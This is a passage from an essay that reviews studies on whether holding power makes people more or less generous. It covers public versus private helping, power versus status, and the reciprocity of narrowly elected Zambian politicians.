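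The two studies may have produced conflicting results because they measured different things. A person can score high on honesty without thinking of herself as especially moral, and feeling powerful is not the same as being able to take 150 points from someone. If DeCelles and colleagues are right, power affects different people in opposite ways, so we can learn little from its average effect.

### Whether generosity depends on an audience

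Dai's idea of a mask implies that powerful people should remain generous where it helps their reputation and become less generous where it doesn't. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results, covering 14,871 people, from experiments that briefly made participants feel powerful or put them in charge. Overall, power had no clear effect on how much people helped others.

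The results changed when Zhu and colleagues separated public from private helping. In the 10 results where others could see, power made people more helpful by 0.75 SD (confidence interval 0.32 to 1.17). In the 13 where nobody could see, it made them less helpful by 0.37 SD, though the confidence interval includes zero (−0.76 to 0.02). The mask explanation predicts this pattern. But the other 83 results did not specify whether anyone could see. Several effects in the researchers' list of studies also have the opposite sign from their own confidence intervals, so errors may account for part of the difference.

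*Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) found that people in high-power roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to help someone when doing so would hurt their own reputation. In another of the paper's studies, of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game. A person who no longer depends on others' approval can stop pretending to be kind, but she can also do kind things she used to avoid because others would disapprove.

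All these experiments give people power for an hour or so at most. For lasting power, the nearest equivalent to a lottery is a very close election, where luck largely decides who wins. For *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016), Enemark, Gibson and colleagues recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost to play games that measure reciprocity, meaning how far people repay what others do for them. Holding office made politicians reciprocate more.

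The Zambian result doesn't fit the simple idea that people mask their real values until they win, then stop returning favours. But elected politicians still need voters and allies, and trading favours is part of the job, so winners may have kept doing it because it still helped them. Reciprocity isn't always admirable either, since an official who reliably returns favours may also do so for people who bribe her. All of these politicians had chosen to run for office, so the study can't show how power would affect someone who never sought it.
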